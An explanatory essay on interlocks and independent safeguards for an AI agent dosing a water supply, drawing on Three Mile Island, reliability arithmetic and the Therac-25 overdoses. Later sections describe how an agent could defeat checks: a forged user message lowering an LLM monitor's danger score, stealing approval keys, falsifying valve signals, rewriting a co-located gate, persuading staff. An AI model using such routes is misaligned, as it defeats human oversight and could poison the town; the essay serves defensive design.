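Other instruments gave signs of trouble. The pressure was falling, but the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, was rising. The operators had learned in training to keep that level within limits, and they feared that the system was filling up completely. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were delivering 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

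The leak lasted over two hours, until operators closed a second valve on the same line. By then much of the reactor core had been without water for long periods. The metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, and later inspections showed that about half of the core had melted.

The indicator light was only one cause of the accident. If the operators had left the emergency pumps at full flow, the core would have survived even with the relief valve stuck open. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists several root causes, including the layout of the pipes and the missing position indicator, and concludes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute for that indicator. A second valve was also in a different position that morning from the one people believed. The summary notes that staff had not correctly reset this isolation valve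 after a test a few days earlier, which left a backup system unavailable.

A relief valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there closed the second valve after about 20 minutes, and the plant suffered no serious harm. The reactor was running at 9% of full power, which made the mistake less dangerous. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do in such a case.

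The walls of the containment building at Three Mile Island held, and little radioactive iodine escaped. A few days after the accident, the water inside the building contained 10.6 million curies of radioactive iodine (the curie is a unit of radioactivity), while only 13 to 17 curies escaped in the first month. But between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of other radioactive gases also escaped. Most of them left through pipes that the plant needed to carry reactor coolant through the walls to a neighbouring building, and then through that building's vents.

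The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards called for position indicators for these valves in every control room (*Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*). An NRC bulletin told plants to instruct operators to check the pressure and other readings rather than rely on the pressurizer level alone. When NRC staff later reviewed the safety display at one plant, they asked for a "direct indication of containment isolation status".

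Engineers also looked for ways to detect the flow itself. EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, evaluated sensors that work like microphones on the outside of a valve or pipe. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests in which six types of valve were 100 to 1,000 times louder open than shut. Such a sensor responds to escaping steam, so it would give a warning even if the command and the position indicator both wrongly suggested that the valve was closed.

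Wrong indications may nonetheless be uncommon. In 1985 the NRC searched plants' event reports and concluded that indicators misreported valve positions too rarely to justify relying only on indicators at the valves. But the search could find only errors that somebody had noticed and reported. At the waterworks, even a rare error could matter a great deal, because the valve is there for cases where the approval is wrong.

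### Sensing the position of the tank valve

If the panel at the waterworks showed "shut" because the controller had told the tank valve to close, that would repeat the mistake at Three Mile Island. Measuring whether the valve's motor has turned is better, but if the coupling between them breaks, the motor can turn while the valve stays open.

The waterworks should measure the valve's position directly. Engineers can mount a limit switch, a small switch that a moving part presses at the end of its travel, so that the valve's stem presses it when the valve is fully shut. If the valve sticks halfway, the stem doesn't reach the switch.

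The switch or its wiring can fail too, so it helps to put two contacts in the same switch. When the valve is shut, contact A is closed and contact B is open, and both change state when the valve leaves the shut position. Exactly one contact should therefore be closed at any time.

| Contact A | Contact B | Interpretation | May the pump run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | Valve shut | Yes |
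| Open | Closed | Valve not shut | No |
| Open | Open | Fault, such as a cut cable | No |
| Closed | Closed | Fault, such as a short circuit or a welded contact | No |

This check catches many electrical faults but not all mechanical ones. If the lever that moves both contacts jams in the "shut" position, the contacts will still give opposite signals, as they do in normal operation. An intruder who can falsify both signals can also produce the combination in the first row of the table.

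When the signal disappears, the system must treat the valve as not shut. A broken wire gives no information about the valve, which might have opened after the break. If the pump could run without a signal, anyone could disable the safeguard by cutting the cable. The waterworks can avoid this by running current through contact A to hold the pump's second contact closed. A cut cable or a power failure then stops the pump, just as an open valve would.

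The drawback is a spurious block, in which the system stops an action it should have allowed. A loose wire can delay a batch even when the valve is shut. While the reservoir has water, a delay is much less harmful than sending an overdose to the town.

### Keys and padlocks

A trapped-key system can enforce the right order without a sensor or any software. A lock on the tank valve releases its key only when the valve is fully shut. Staff carry the key to the pump's panel and turn it, which lets the pump's second contact close. The panel then traps the key until somebody switches the pump circuit off, so nobody can open the valve before then.

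An agent can't turn the key or carry it across the room, so a person has to do both for every batch. That may be tolerable at a works that treats a few batches a day. A spare key would defeat the arrangement, as would a worn lock that releases the key before the valve has closed.

Lockout serves a different purpose, which is to protect technicians while they work on the pump. Before starting, they switch off its power supply at an isolating device, and each technician fixes a padlock to the device. Nobody can restore the power until every technician has removed their own padlock. At the waterworks, this would protect them even from a properly approved command.

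Padlocks work only if people use them correctly. According to HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), isolation failures are among the main causes of oil and gas releases from British offshore installations. Inspectors found plant drawings that did not match the pipes, which can lead staff to isolate the wrong section. Scott Templeton, an HSE inspector, said most operators had suitable procedures on paper but people were not following them.

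### When a shut valve leaks

A limit switch can correctly show that the tank valve is shut while water leaks past the valve's seal. Engineers call a valve that leaks this way a passing valve. HSE asks offshore operators whether they have defined an acceptable leakage rate, and the waterworks needs to define one too.

Suppose the tank valve leaks 2 cubic metres an hour into the main. The reservoir water contains 10 mg/l of the chemical, and at night the town uses only 20 cubic metres an hour, of which the reservoir supplies 18 and the leak 2. If the batch contains 25 mg/l, the mixture in the main comes to 11.5 mg/l, which is within the works' limit of 30. But if the commit gate has also failed and the batch contains 250 mg/l, the mixture reaches 34 mg/l, which is over the limit.

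HSE's guidance grades isolation for maintenance work by how well it copes with such leaks, and Hall's *Key aspects of HS(G) 253* explains the three grades. Non-proved isolation relies on shut valves with no way to test them. Proved isolation adds a bleed, a small outlet that shows whether the valves are leaking. Positive isolation separates the equipment completely, for instance by removing a length of pipe or bolting a solid plate across it. NHS Lothian's *Planning and Performing Suitable Isolations Procedure* (2023) requires a plug or blank in its own positive isolations in case a valve leaks.

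The required grade depends on the fluid, the pressure, the size of the pipe and the number of people at risk. In one of Hall's examples, two fitters working on a water main may rely on a single shut valve, though Hall prefers two valves. The same tables would require proved isolation if the main carried a harmful liquid, and they require positive isolation for toxic gas in a wide pipe. These rules protect workers rather than a town's drinking water, but they suggest that one untested valve is not enough for a tank that might hold an overdose.

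Removing a length of pipe before every batch would be impractical. The waterworks could instead use two valves in series with a bleed between them, an arrangement called double block and bleed. Water that passes the first valve runs out through the bleed to a drain before it can reach the town. A flow sensor at the bleed can stop the pump if it detects a leak. Staff would still have to check that the bleed isn't blocked, since the sensor reads no flow whether the bleed is blocked or the first valve is sealing perfectly.

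Hall advises against using ordinary control valves, which regulate flow, for isolation. Valves deteriorate, and repeated testing can hide this. HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves* describes operators who, when an emergency valve failed its first test, repeated the test until it passed and then returned the valve to normal service. The first result matters most because the valve must work on the first attempt in an emergency.

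### A reading from ten minutes ago

Even an accurate reading of the tank valve becomes unreliable with age. Suppose the valve is shut at 10:00, the controller stores that reading, and the sensor then loses its network connection. At 10:01 somebody opens the valve to release the previous batch, but the stored value is still "shut". If the pump's contact depends on that value, an approved command at 10:10 will start the pump while the tank is open to the town.

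The paired contacts don't help here, because the stored reading was valid when the sensor sent it. The controller must also check the reading's age. The sensor can attach a time to each reading, or a counter that goes up by one with every message. If the time is too old or the counter stops rising, the controller must treat the valve as not shut. The time has to come from the sensor, since a gateway that resends an old reading might stamp it with the current time.

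The acceptable age of a reading depends on how quickly the valve can move. If a valve takes 20 seconds to open fully, it can be only slightly open one second after it read closed, but ten minutes after that reading it could have been fully open and letting water through for more than nine minutes. Paper records also go out of date. At Three Mile Island, staff had no systematic check of valve positions when shifts changed, so an incoming crew could inherit an old mistake.

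For the tank valve, a direct electrical circuit is simpler than a stored reading. The current that holds the pump's contact closed runs through the valve's switch, so the contact opens almost as soon as the valve starts to move, even in the middle of a batch.

Staff need equally direct evidence that the relay has disconnected the agent. A screen that shows "disconnected" because software has sent the command is no better than the light at Three Mile Island. The relay's moving part should operate a separate contact that shows its position, and staff should occasionally send a test signal down the cable to confirm that nothing arrives.

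## What requiring both conditions achieves

The waterworks' two safeguards are a commit gate that checks approvals and a shut tank valve with a switch that reports its position. The pump may run only if somebody has validly approved this exact dose and the switch confirms that the valve is shut.

Each condition can be true, false or unknown. A condition is unknown if, for example, the gate can't read its list of used nonces or somebody has cut the valve's cable. The two conditions have nine possible combinations, and the pump may run in only one of them, when both are true.

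| | Valve confirmed shut | Valve not shut | Valve position unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval valid | Pump may run | Blocked | Blocked |
| Approval missing or wrong | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Approval impossible to check | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Each unknown counts as a refusal, as it does for each safeguard on its own.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes the same rule for AI agents in high-risk work. Each mandatory check returns 1, 0 or unknown, and the agent may act only if every check returns 1. A check can be left out as irrelevant only if the written policy records why. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of ways to authorize the actions of robots and vehicles, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose view of an aisle is partly blocked. If the robot can reliably confirm only 0.8 metres of clearance and the move needs more, the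 system should refuse the move, even though the aisle may be clear.

### Why a combined score is weaker

Requiring both conditions prevents one from compensating for the other, which can happen when they are added into a single risk score. Suppose a missing approval counted for 0.6 and an open valve for 0.4, and the system blocked the pump at 0.5. The pump would then send an approved dose into an open tank, because an open valve alone scores only 0.4.

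Zabolotnii found this pattern in a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for login details scores only 0.38 from that probability, so it gets through.

Zabolotnii also compared the two approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent tried to write a file. With published example weights, the score let through 56 of the 63 faults that should have blocked the agent, and all 24 that should have gone to a person for review. After Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it matched the strict rule in every case. For warnings that are either on or off, the score and the strict rule agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any single warning is enough to block. The waterworks could get the same result by lowering its threshold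 to 0.4, but then the points would serve no purpose.

### Where to join the conditions

Software could apply the rule by reading the approval and the valve signal and then sending the pump a single "run" command. But anything further along the chain, such as an engineer at a workstation or a faulty controller, could still send "run" without applying the rule.

It is better to join the conditions at the motor's power supply, where two contacts apply the rule without software. Operators, engineers and technicians all need current from that supply to turn the motor, so one pair of contacts controls every way they can start it.

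If the motor draws more current than the contacts can carry, the contacts can go in the enable line instead, a low-power circuit that must be live before the motor's drive will run. The protection is weaker if the drive's software reads the enable line, since a programming error or a changed setting could make the drive ignore it.

The gate's contact, like the valve's, should need power to stay closed. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, explain that the same fault can be dangerous in one design and safe in another. Losing hydraulic pressure is dangerous if a valve needs that pressure to reach its safe position, but it only interrupts production if the valve moves to its safe position when the pressure disappears.

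### Conditions that must last

Suppose the pump starts at 10:00 and runs for an hour, and staff finish testing the batch at 12:00. The approval and the shut valve are needed for different lengths of time.

| Condition | At 10:00 | 10:00 to 11:00, pump running | 11:00 to 12:00, awaiting the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current approval for this command | Necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Tank valve shut | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |

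The approval expires five seconds after the software signs it. If the gate kept checking the expiry, it would stop every batch almost immediately. The gate should still open its contact if somebody withdraws the approval or the pump has delivered the approved amount.

Zabolotnii makes a similar distinction for human reviewers. A qualified reviewer must be available when the agent asks for a review, but an approval remains valid if the reviewer later becomes unavailable. It lapses if the information the reviewer saw changes before the agent acts.

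The tank valve has to stay shut for the whole two hours. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* lists this kind of check, which requires an action to be safe over the relevant future period as well as when it begins.

The pump's contacts can't enforce this after 11:00, because the pump is already off. If somebody opens the valve at 11:30, an overdosed batch will flow to the town even though both contacts are working. The waterworks therefore needs a second lock, on the valve, that releases only when staff have recorded a passed test for that batch. Opening the valve is then an action with its own commit point. A spring-closed valve that needs power to open would also stay shut in a power cut.

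### Four premises

The case for requiring both conditions is that an unapproved overdose can reach the town only if the gate fails and the containment fails too. This depends on four premises:

1. Every route to the effect passes through the safeguards.
2. Either condition can block the pump by itself.
3. The two safeguards do not fail together.
4. Leaving the pump off is safe.

Placing the contacts in the motor's supply covers most routes, but it cannot stop chemical that enters the tank without that motor. There may be a second dosing pump on another circuit. Some pumps also let liquid drain through them when they are off, if the chemical store stands higher than the tank.

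If one condition can override the other, the two no longer block the pump independently. This would happen if a senior engineer's approval could close both contacts, or if the gate's computer read the valve switch and then operated both contacts. In the second case, an error in the computer could start the pump with the tank open and no approval.

Even when the conditions are separate, both protect the town only against unapproved commands. If somebody approves 25 mg/l by mistake, the gate closes its contact as designed, and the town depends on the shut tank and the batch test alone. If the valve is stuck open while its switch indicates "shut", the town depends on the gate alone.

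Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they use separate equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a storage tank with a separate safety instrumented system that prevents overflow if the ordinary control system fails. A single event, such as a power surge that welds both contacts at the waterworks, can still cause both safeguards to fail.

Leaving the pump off is safe only while the reservoir can supply the town. If the reservoir were empty, or if the pump were adding disinfectant to water already on its way to customers, blocking the pump could cause harm. The waterworks would then have to reconsider every "unknown" in the first table.

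### How often both would fail

Reliability engineers can estimate how much a second safeguard helps. They focus on dangerous undetected failures, which stop a safeguard from working but remain hidden until someone tests or needs it. One example is a contact that has welded shut. If the gate ends each batch by opening its contact, staff will notice a weld there because the pump keeps running. The valve's contact normally opens when the pump is already off, so a weld there can go unnoticed until the next test.

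Let L be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. Suppose each safeguard has one such failure per million hours, so L is 0.000001 per hour, and staff test both once a year, so T is 8,760 hours.

Just after a test, the probability that a safeguard has failed is close to zero. It then rises almost steadily to LT, or 0.0088, just before the next test. The average over the year is LT/2, or about 0.0044. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that this is also the average fraction of time the safeguard is out of action, here 38 hours a year.

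If the safeguards are independent, the probability that both have failed after t hours is about (Lt)². Its average over the year is (LT)²/3, or 0.000026. Multiplying the two yearly averages of 0.0044 would give only 0.000019, which is too low because both safeguards are most likely to have failed at the same time of year, shortly before the next test.

To account for shared causes, engineers assume that a fraction, b, of failures disables both safeguards at once and that the rest are independent. The average probability becomes ((1−b)LT)²/3 + bLT/2. If b is 5%, independent failures contribute 0.000023 and shared failures contribute 0.000219, which is about nine tenths of the total remaining risk of 0.00024.

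IEC 61508, an international standard on electronic safety systems, groups such probabilities into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the probability range for each level for systems that rarely have to act.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failing when needed | Waterworks example in this range |
|---|---|---|
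| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | None |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | One safeguard: 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Two safeguards, 5% shared failures: 0.00024 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Two independent safeguards: 0.000026 |

The shared failures move the pair from the range for level 4 to the range for level 3. Because of these failures, with b at 5%, a second safeguard of the same quality can reduce the risk at most twentyfold, even if the two never fail independently in the same year. Here it reduces the risk eighteenfold. Reducing the shared causes of failure would help more than adding a third contact with the same weakness.

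The simple formulas agree with more detailed published ones. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the two formulas without shared failures and obtain 0.0000256 for the same failure rate and test interval. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* contains the formula with shared failures, assuming the yearly test finds every fault. The 61508 Association's formula also includes repair time and failures that the equipment detects itself. Without those terms, its independent part is 2 × T/2 × T/3 × ((1−b)L)², which equals ((1−b)LT)²/3.

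### What the figures leave out

The result is sensitive to the failure rate, L. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers often predict failure rates that are a tenth or less of those seen in operation. If the true rate at the waterworks were ten times higher than assumed, two safeguards with 5% shared failures would both fail with a probability of 0.0045, about the same as one safeguard at the assumed rate.

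The 61508 Association works through an example of a system that shuts off a pipe when the pressure is too high. It has three pressure sensors, duplicated computers and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The valves contribute most of the average probability of failure, 0.00105 out of 0.00129, while the computers contribute 0.000002. The Association assumes that 10% of the valves' failures affect both valves, and those failures account for about nine tenths of the valves' contribution.

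These figures suggest that the system reduces risk by a factor of 777. The factor fell to 295 after the Association increased the shared fractions for groups of three components and allowed for imperfect tests. The yearly valve test it gives as an example would miss internal leaks, which account for 15% of failures in the data it uses. The tank valve at the waterworks could pass the same test and still leak.

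Disconnecting both safeguards to repair one also adds risk. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that if a plant does this for a month at every repair, it adds 0.00146 to the average probability of failure, 57 times as much as hidden failures of two independent safeguards add. The waterworks can avoid this extra risk by not dosing during repairs, as long as the reservoir lasts.

Finally, the formulas assume that the safeguards rarely have to act. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the simple formula to at most one demand a year and two per test interval. A demand at the waterworks is a bad command that the safeguards have to stop, and a faulty agent could send thousands of them.

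The risk of an accident rises much more slowly than the number of bad commands, because a contact that works at noon will almost certainly work a minute later. But an agent that tries constantly would get through as soon as both safeguards had failed. If 5% of failures are shared, the probability of that happening before the yearly test is about 0.0005, or one year in 2,000, which is roughly twice the probability that a single attempt at a random time would succeed. This assumes that the agent can only wait for equipment to break.

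### More conditions, more spurious blocks

Requiring both conditions makes dangerous failures rarer but spurious blocks more common. Either condition can stop the pump, so either can stop it by mistake. If each wrongly blocks one batch in 200, together they wrongly block about one in 100. A plant that treats four batches a day would then have about 15 spurious blocks a year, up from about seven with one condition. With ten such conditions, it would have about 71.

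Hauge and colleagues caution that these failures have consequences even though engineers class them as "safe". Production stops, and restarting a plant is itself hazardous. At the waterworks, repeated delays could empty the reservoir, and staff tired of the delays might bridge a contact with wire.

One remedy is to use three switches on the valve and accept the position that at least two indicate. A single faulty switch then can't block the pump or start it with a false "shut". This is less safe than requiring all three to indicate "shut", because two faulty switches can produce a false reading. It also doesn't help if all three are mounted on the same loose bracket.

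### Software and a searching agent

The main objection to this arithmetic is that it describes equipment that wears out. Hauge and colleagues distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in design, software, installation or operation. IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate the probability of random hardware failures, but mostly handles systematic ones through good working methods. Hauge and colleagues favor estimating both, because systematic failures can make up most of the total and can affect several components at once.

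Suppose the gate's program was written with an error that makes it accept any command once the batch number reaches 1,000. The gate passes every yearly test through batch 999. No failure rate L describes this error, and repeating the old tests doesn't make the program more reliable.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* recommends modelling software that acts on demand with the same probability of failure for each demand, however long the software has been in service, instead of the average used for hardware. That average depends on tests and repairs, which have no direct equivalent for an unchanged program.

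Even the software model works only if bad commands arrive more or less at random. An agent looking for a way past the gate can choose its commands. If one possible command in a million gets through, an agent that tries a different one every millisecond will find it within 17 minutes.

Zabolotnii cites a research system that stopped an agent's tool calls if a language model gave them a danger score of 3 or more out of 10. When the system's developers added a forged user message, the average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so the action would have gone ahead. No part of the system had failed, but the model calculated its score from text that included the forged message.

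Designers can also miss a kind of attack, and requiring every check to pass doesn't help against a fault that none of the checks can detect. Zabolotnii had a model from another vendor, which had not seen the checks, write 124 further test cases. The strict rule and the tuned score each let through 35 of the 79 faults among them.

An agent could also attack both safeguards deliberately, for instance by stealing the key that signs approvals and then falsifying the valve signal. The agent would then be the common cause of both failures. If every failure were shared, b would be 100% and the formula would return to LT/2, the figure for one safeguard. Nobody has a good way to estimate b for a capable attacker, so 0.00024 shouldn't be presented as the probability that an agent gets past both safeguards.

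### Limits that skill cannot change

The best reply is that some barriers hold no matter how clever the attacker is. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* summarizes a report that Vermeer and Heitzenrater wrote for RAND, a US research organization. They argue that physics, computation and information theory would limit even a superintelligent agent, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits.

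They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they use only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan identify the real one.

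Gruetzemacher applies the same idea to infrastructure. Hardware would stop robots from working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorization. Large power plants and grids would keep a physical emergency shutdown that a cyberattack alone could not bypass, and two people would have to authenticate physically before a restart.

The open contact at the waterworks is already a simple barrier of this kind. An agent can't get current across it by writing better commands or sending them faster. The objection about searching agents is therefore much weaker against an open contact than against a program that reads text.

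Physics guarantees only that an open contact blocks the current. It doesn't guarantee that the contact is open, that the motor has no other supply or that the right conditions control the contact. An agent may still be able to close the contact by falsifying the signal that controls it.

People can also close the gap. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an agent might try to persuade or deceive somebody with access, but they argue that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the agent, and that requiring several people to agree makes it harder. This works best if the people judge independently. In that case, an agent with a one-in-ten chance of persuading each of two people has a one-in-100 chance of persuading both. If both rely on the same false reading from the intake sensor, the second person may add almost no protection.

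Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their argument as a hypothesis that needs testing, "not a claim that perfect defense is possible". They aim to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* still lists as an open question which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the examples for robots and power plants have limitations and need much more technical detail. The examples also rely on the assumption that systems that are secure today would resist a superintelligent agent, and doubt about that assumption is part of the objection.

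The reply is therefore stronger for the tank valve than for the commit gate. A switch, a wire and a contact can prevent the pump from running while the valve is open, without any software. The gate's checks need a computer, so its contact is only as reliable as the program that controls it.

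## Gates that run on the software they are meant to stop

The commit gate at the waterworks needs a computer, and the cheapest one is the server that already runs the agent. A gate installed there would check signatures, digests and nonces as well as before and pass the same tests. But anyone who gained control of the server, including the agent if it found a way to act as administrator, could rewrite the gate's program to close the contact for every command.

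### What a gate can share with the agent

A gate depends on the agent's system when the two share something that would disable the gate if it alone failed or was changed.

| Shared component | One event that disables the gate |
|---|---|
| Process (a running program) | The agent's program unloads the gate's code or stops calling it |
| Memory | A programming error overwrites the variable that records whether a command has approval |
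| Operating system | An intruder takes over the kernel, the core of the system, and alters the gate while it runs |
| Administrator account | Somebody with a stolen password replaces the gate's program |
| Configuration files | An edit switches the checks off or raises the limit from 30 mg/l to 300 |
| Update channel | One faulty or malicious update reaches the agent and the gate together |

Moving the gate to its own computer removes the first three dependencies, but the other three can remain. For example, if one password opens both computers, anyone who steals it can get into both.

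Some shared faults are harmless. If the server loses power, the gate and the agent both stop, but the gate's contact needs power to stay closed, so it opens and the pump stops too. A frozen gate program is more dangerous, because the computer may keep the contact closed after the program has stopped checking anything. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that opens the contact unless the program sends it a pulse every second or so. The timer doesn't help if somebody has altered the program, because it can still send pulses.

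### From a prompt to a wire

A designer can put the check anywhere from inside the agent's own instructions to a circuit with no software at all.

| Where the check is | What this step gains | What it costs | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the agent's prompt | The agent can plan around the rule | Almost nothing | The model ignores the instruction |
| A hook, which is code that the agent's host program runs before each tool call | The model can't ignore a refusal | A short delay per call | A change to the host program |
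| A separate process on the same computer | The operating system keeps the agent out of the gate's memory | Messages between two programs | Control of the operating system |
| A separate machine | The gate has its own operating system | Another computer to maintain, and a link that can fail | A shared password or update; a flaw in the gate's program |
| Separate programmable hardware, such as a small dedicated controller | Fewer functions to attack and test | Specialist programming; slower changes | A new program, or a flaw in the old one |
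| Hard-wired logic | No program to change | Only simple conditions; rewiring for every change | A welded contact, or a person with a piece of wire |

A virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a complete computer, provides more isolation than a separate process but less than a separate machine. It has its own operating system, but the host computer's software can usually read and change everything inside it.

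The tank valve's contact at the waterworks is already in the last row. The commit gate can't go there, because verifying a signature takes far more logic than anyone would build from relays, but part of its work can. At the normal flow of 400 cubic metres an hour, the limit of 30 mg/l corresponds to 12 kilograms of chemical an hour. If the works installs a pump that can't deliver more than that, no program can make it dose at 250 mg/l at that flow. The pump is a cruder safeguard than the gate, since at half the flow the same 12 kilograms an hour would give 60 mg/l.

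### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced many of the usual hardware interlocks with software. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' records.

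The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable, which rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror let the operator aim with ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron or mirror position, the dose could be lethal.

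The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. On the Therac-25, three small switches still sensed the turntable's position, but they sent it to the computer, where a program determined whether the beam could start. The equivalent at the waterworks would be to connect the valve's switch to the controller instead of running the pump's circuit through the switch.

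Two of the overdoses happened in the spring of 1986 in Tyler, Texas. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its bending magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, the routine that set the beam did not register the change, while another routine moved the turntable to the position for electrons, and no check compared the two settings. In the first case the screen displayed a dose of 6 units out of 202, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. Simulations later estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The prescribed dose was 180. Both patients died from their overdoses.

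The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Texas accidents, he traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data. The error was only a nuisance on that machine because its protective circuits kept the beam off.

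A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command to prepare the machine for treatment. While the machine was getting ready, a routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 each time. The software checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was stored in a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero.

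| Pass through the routine | Value of Class3 | Did the software check the turntable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 255 | 255 | Yes |
| 256 | 0 | No |
| 257 | 1 | Yes |

The operator gave the command while the variable was zero, so the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the mirror still in its path. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April of complications related to the overdose. AECL corrected the error by having the routine set the variable to a fixed number instead of adding one to it.

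Others had already asked for a safeguard outside the computer. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant to the clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable. That November, Canada's radiation protection authority asked AECL for an independent interlock. AECL installed neither at the time. After the Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL then added the sensor, a hardware interlock for the turntable, and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing.

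### Why testing missed the errors

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned this, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL had done most of its testing on the complete machine and very little on the software alone.

Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal either error. The Texas fault appeared only when somebody typed quickly, and the hospital's physicist had to practise before he could reproduce it. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist told him to type faster. For the Yakima fault, suppose that each "set" command had a one-in-256 chance of arriving at the wrong moment. A tester who gave the command 100 times would still have about a two-in-three chance of missing the fault. The real chance per command was probably lower, since the machine in Texas had treated more than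 500 patients before its first serious accident.

The formal safety analysis, from 1983, could not have found the errors. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It apparently counted only hardware failures as computer failures. On that basis it gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, with no justification for the number.

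Experience with the older machines was misleading too. AECL developed the Therac-25's software from that of the Therac-6, an earlier model that produced only X-rays, and Leveson and Turner suggest that reusing parts of the Therac-6 design may explain some of the Therac-25's problems. AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20, whose safety record depended on both its software and its protective circuits, so that record couldn't show how the software would behave without the circuits. The same applies to an agent that has run for years behind a hard-wired interlock. Before the waterworks removes an interlock that seems to do nothing, it should find out how often the interlock has opened its contact and why.

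The hospitals also had little chance to notice a pattern. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on one of the turntable's switches, although it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switches and told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Yakima's machine had the new switches before both overdoses there. When Yakima reported the first overdose, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

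Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause, and they criticize AECL's software engineering as well as the missing interlocks. Better programming might have prevented these particular overdoses. But the Therac-20's circuits worked without anybody having to know about either error, which is the main advantage of a separate safeguard. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, an article written 30 years later, that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them. The advantage can then be lost even though the hardware is still in place, because a relay that opens only on a program's command depends on that program.

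### "Physical" enforcement inside the agent's software

Some designs for AI agents describe enforcement by software as "physical". *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes an open-source system that gives agents a long-term memory and checks their actions. The system first inserts the relevant rules into the agent's prompt. Lupascu and Lupascu call this advisory enforcement and describe it as "effective in approximately 95% of cases". They give no data for this figure and call their evaluation architectural rather than empirical.

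Even if the figure is right, it is too low for a dosing pump. If each forbidden command has a 5% chance of getting past the rules, and the chances are independent, an agent that issues 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Lupascu and Lupascu agree that this isn't good enough for high-stakes actions such as payments or deleting data, so they add three layers of what they call physical enforcement.

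The main layer is a hook that OpenClaw, the program that hosts the agent, runs before each tool call. The hook rejects the call if the rules forbid it. The second layer is a separate server that scans the messages between the agent and its language model. The third is another set of hooks, for programs that contact the model through a particular software library, and these hooks run inside those programs.

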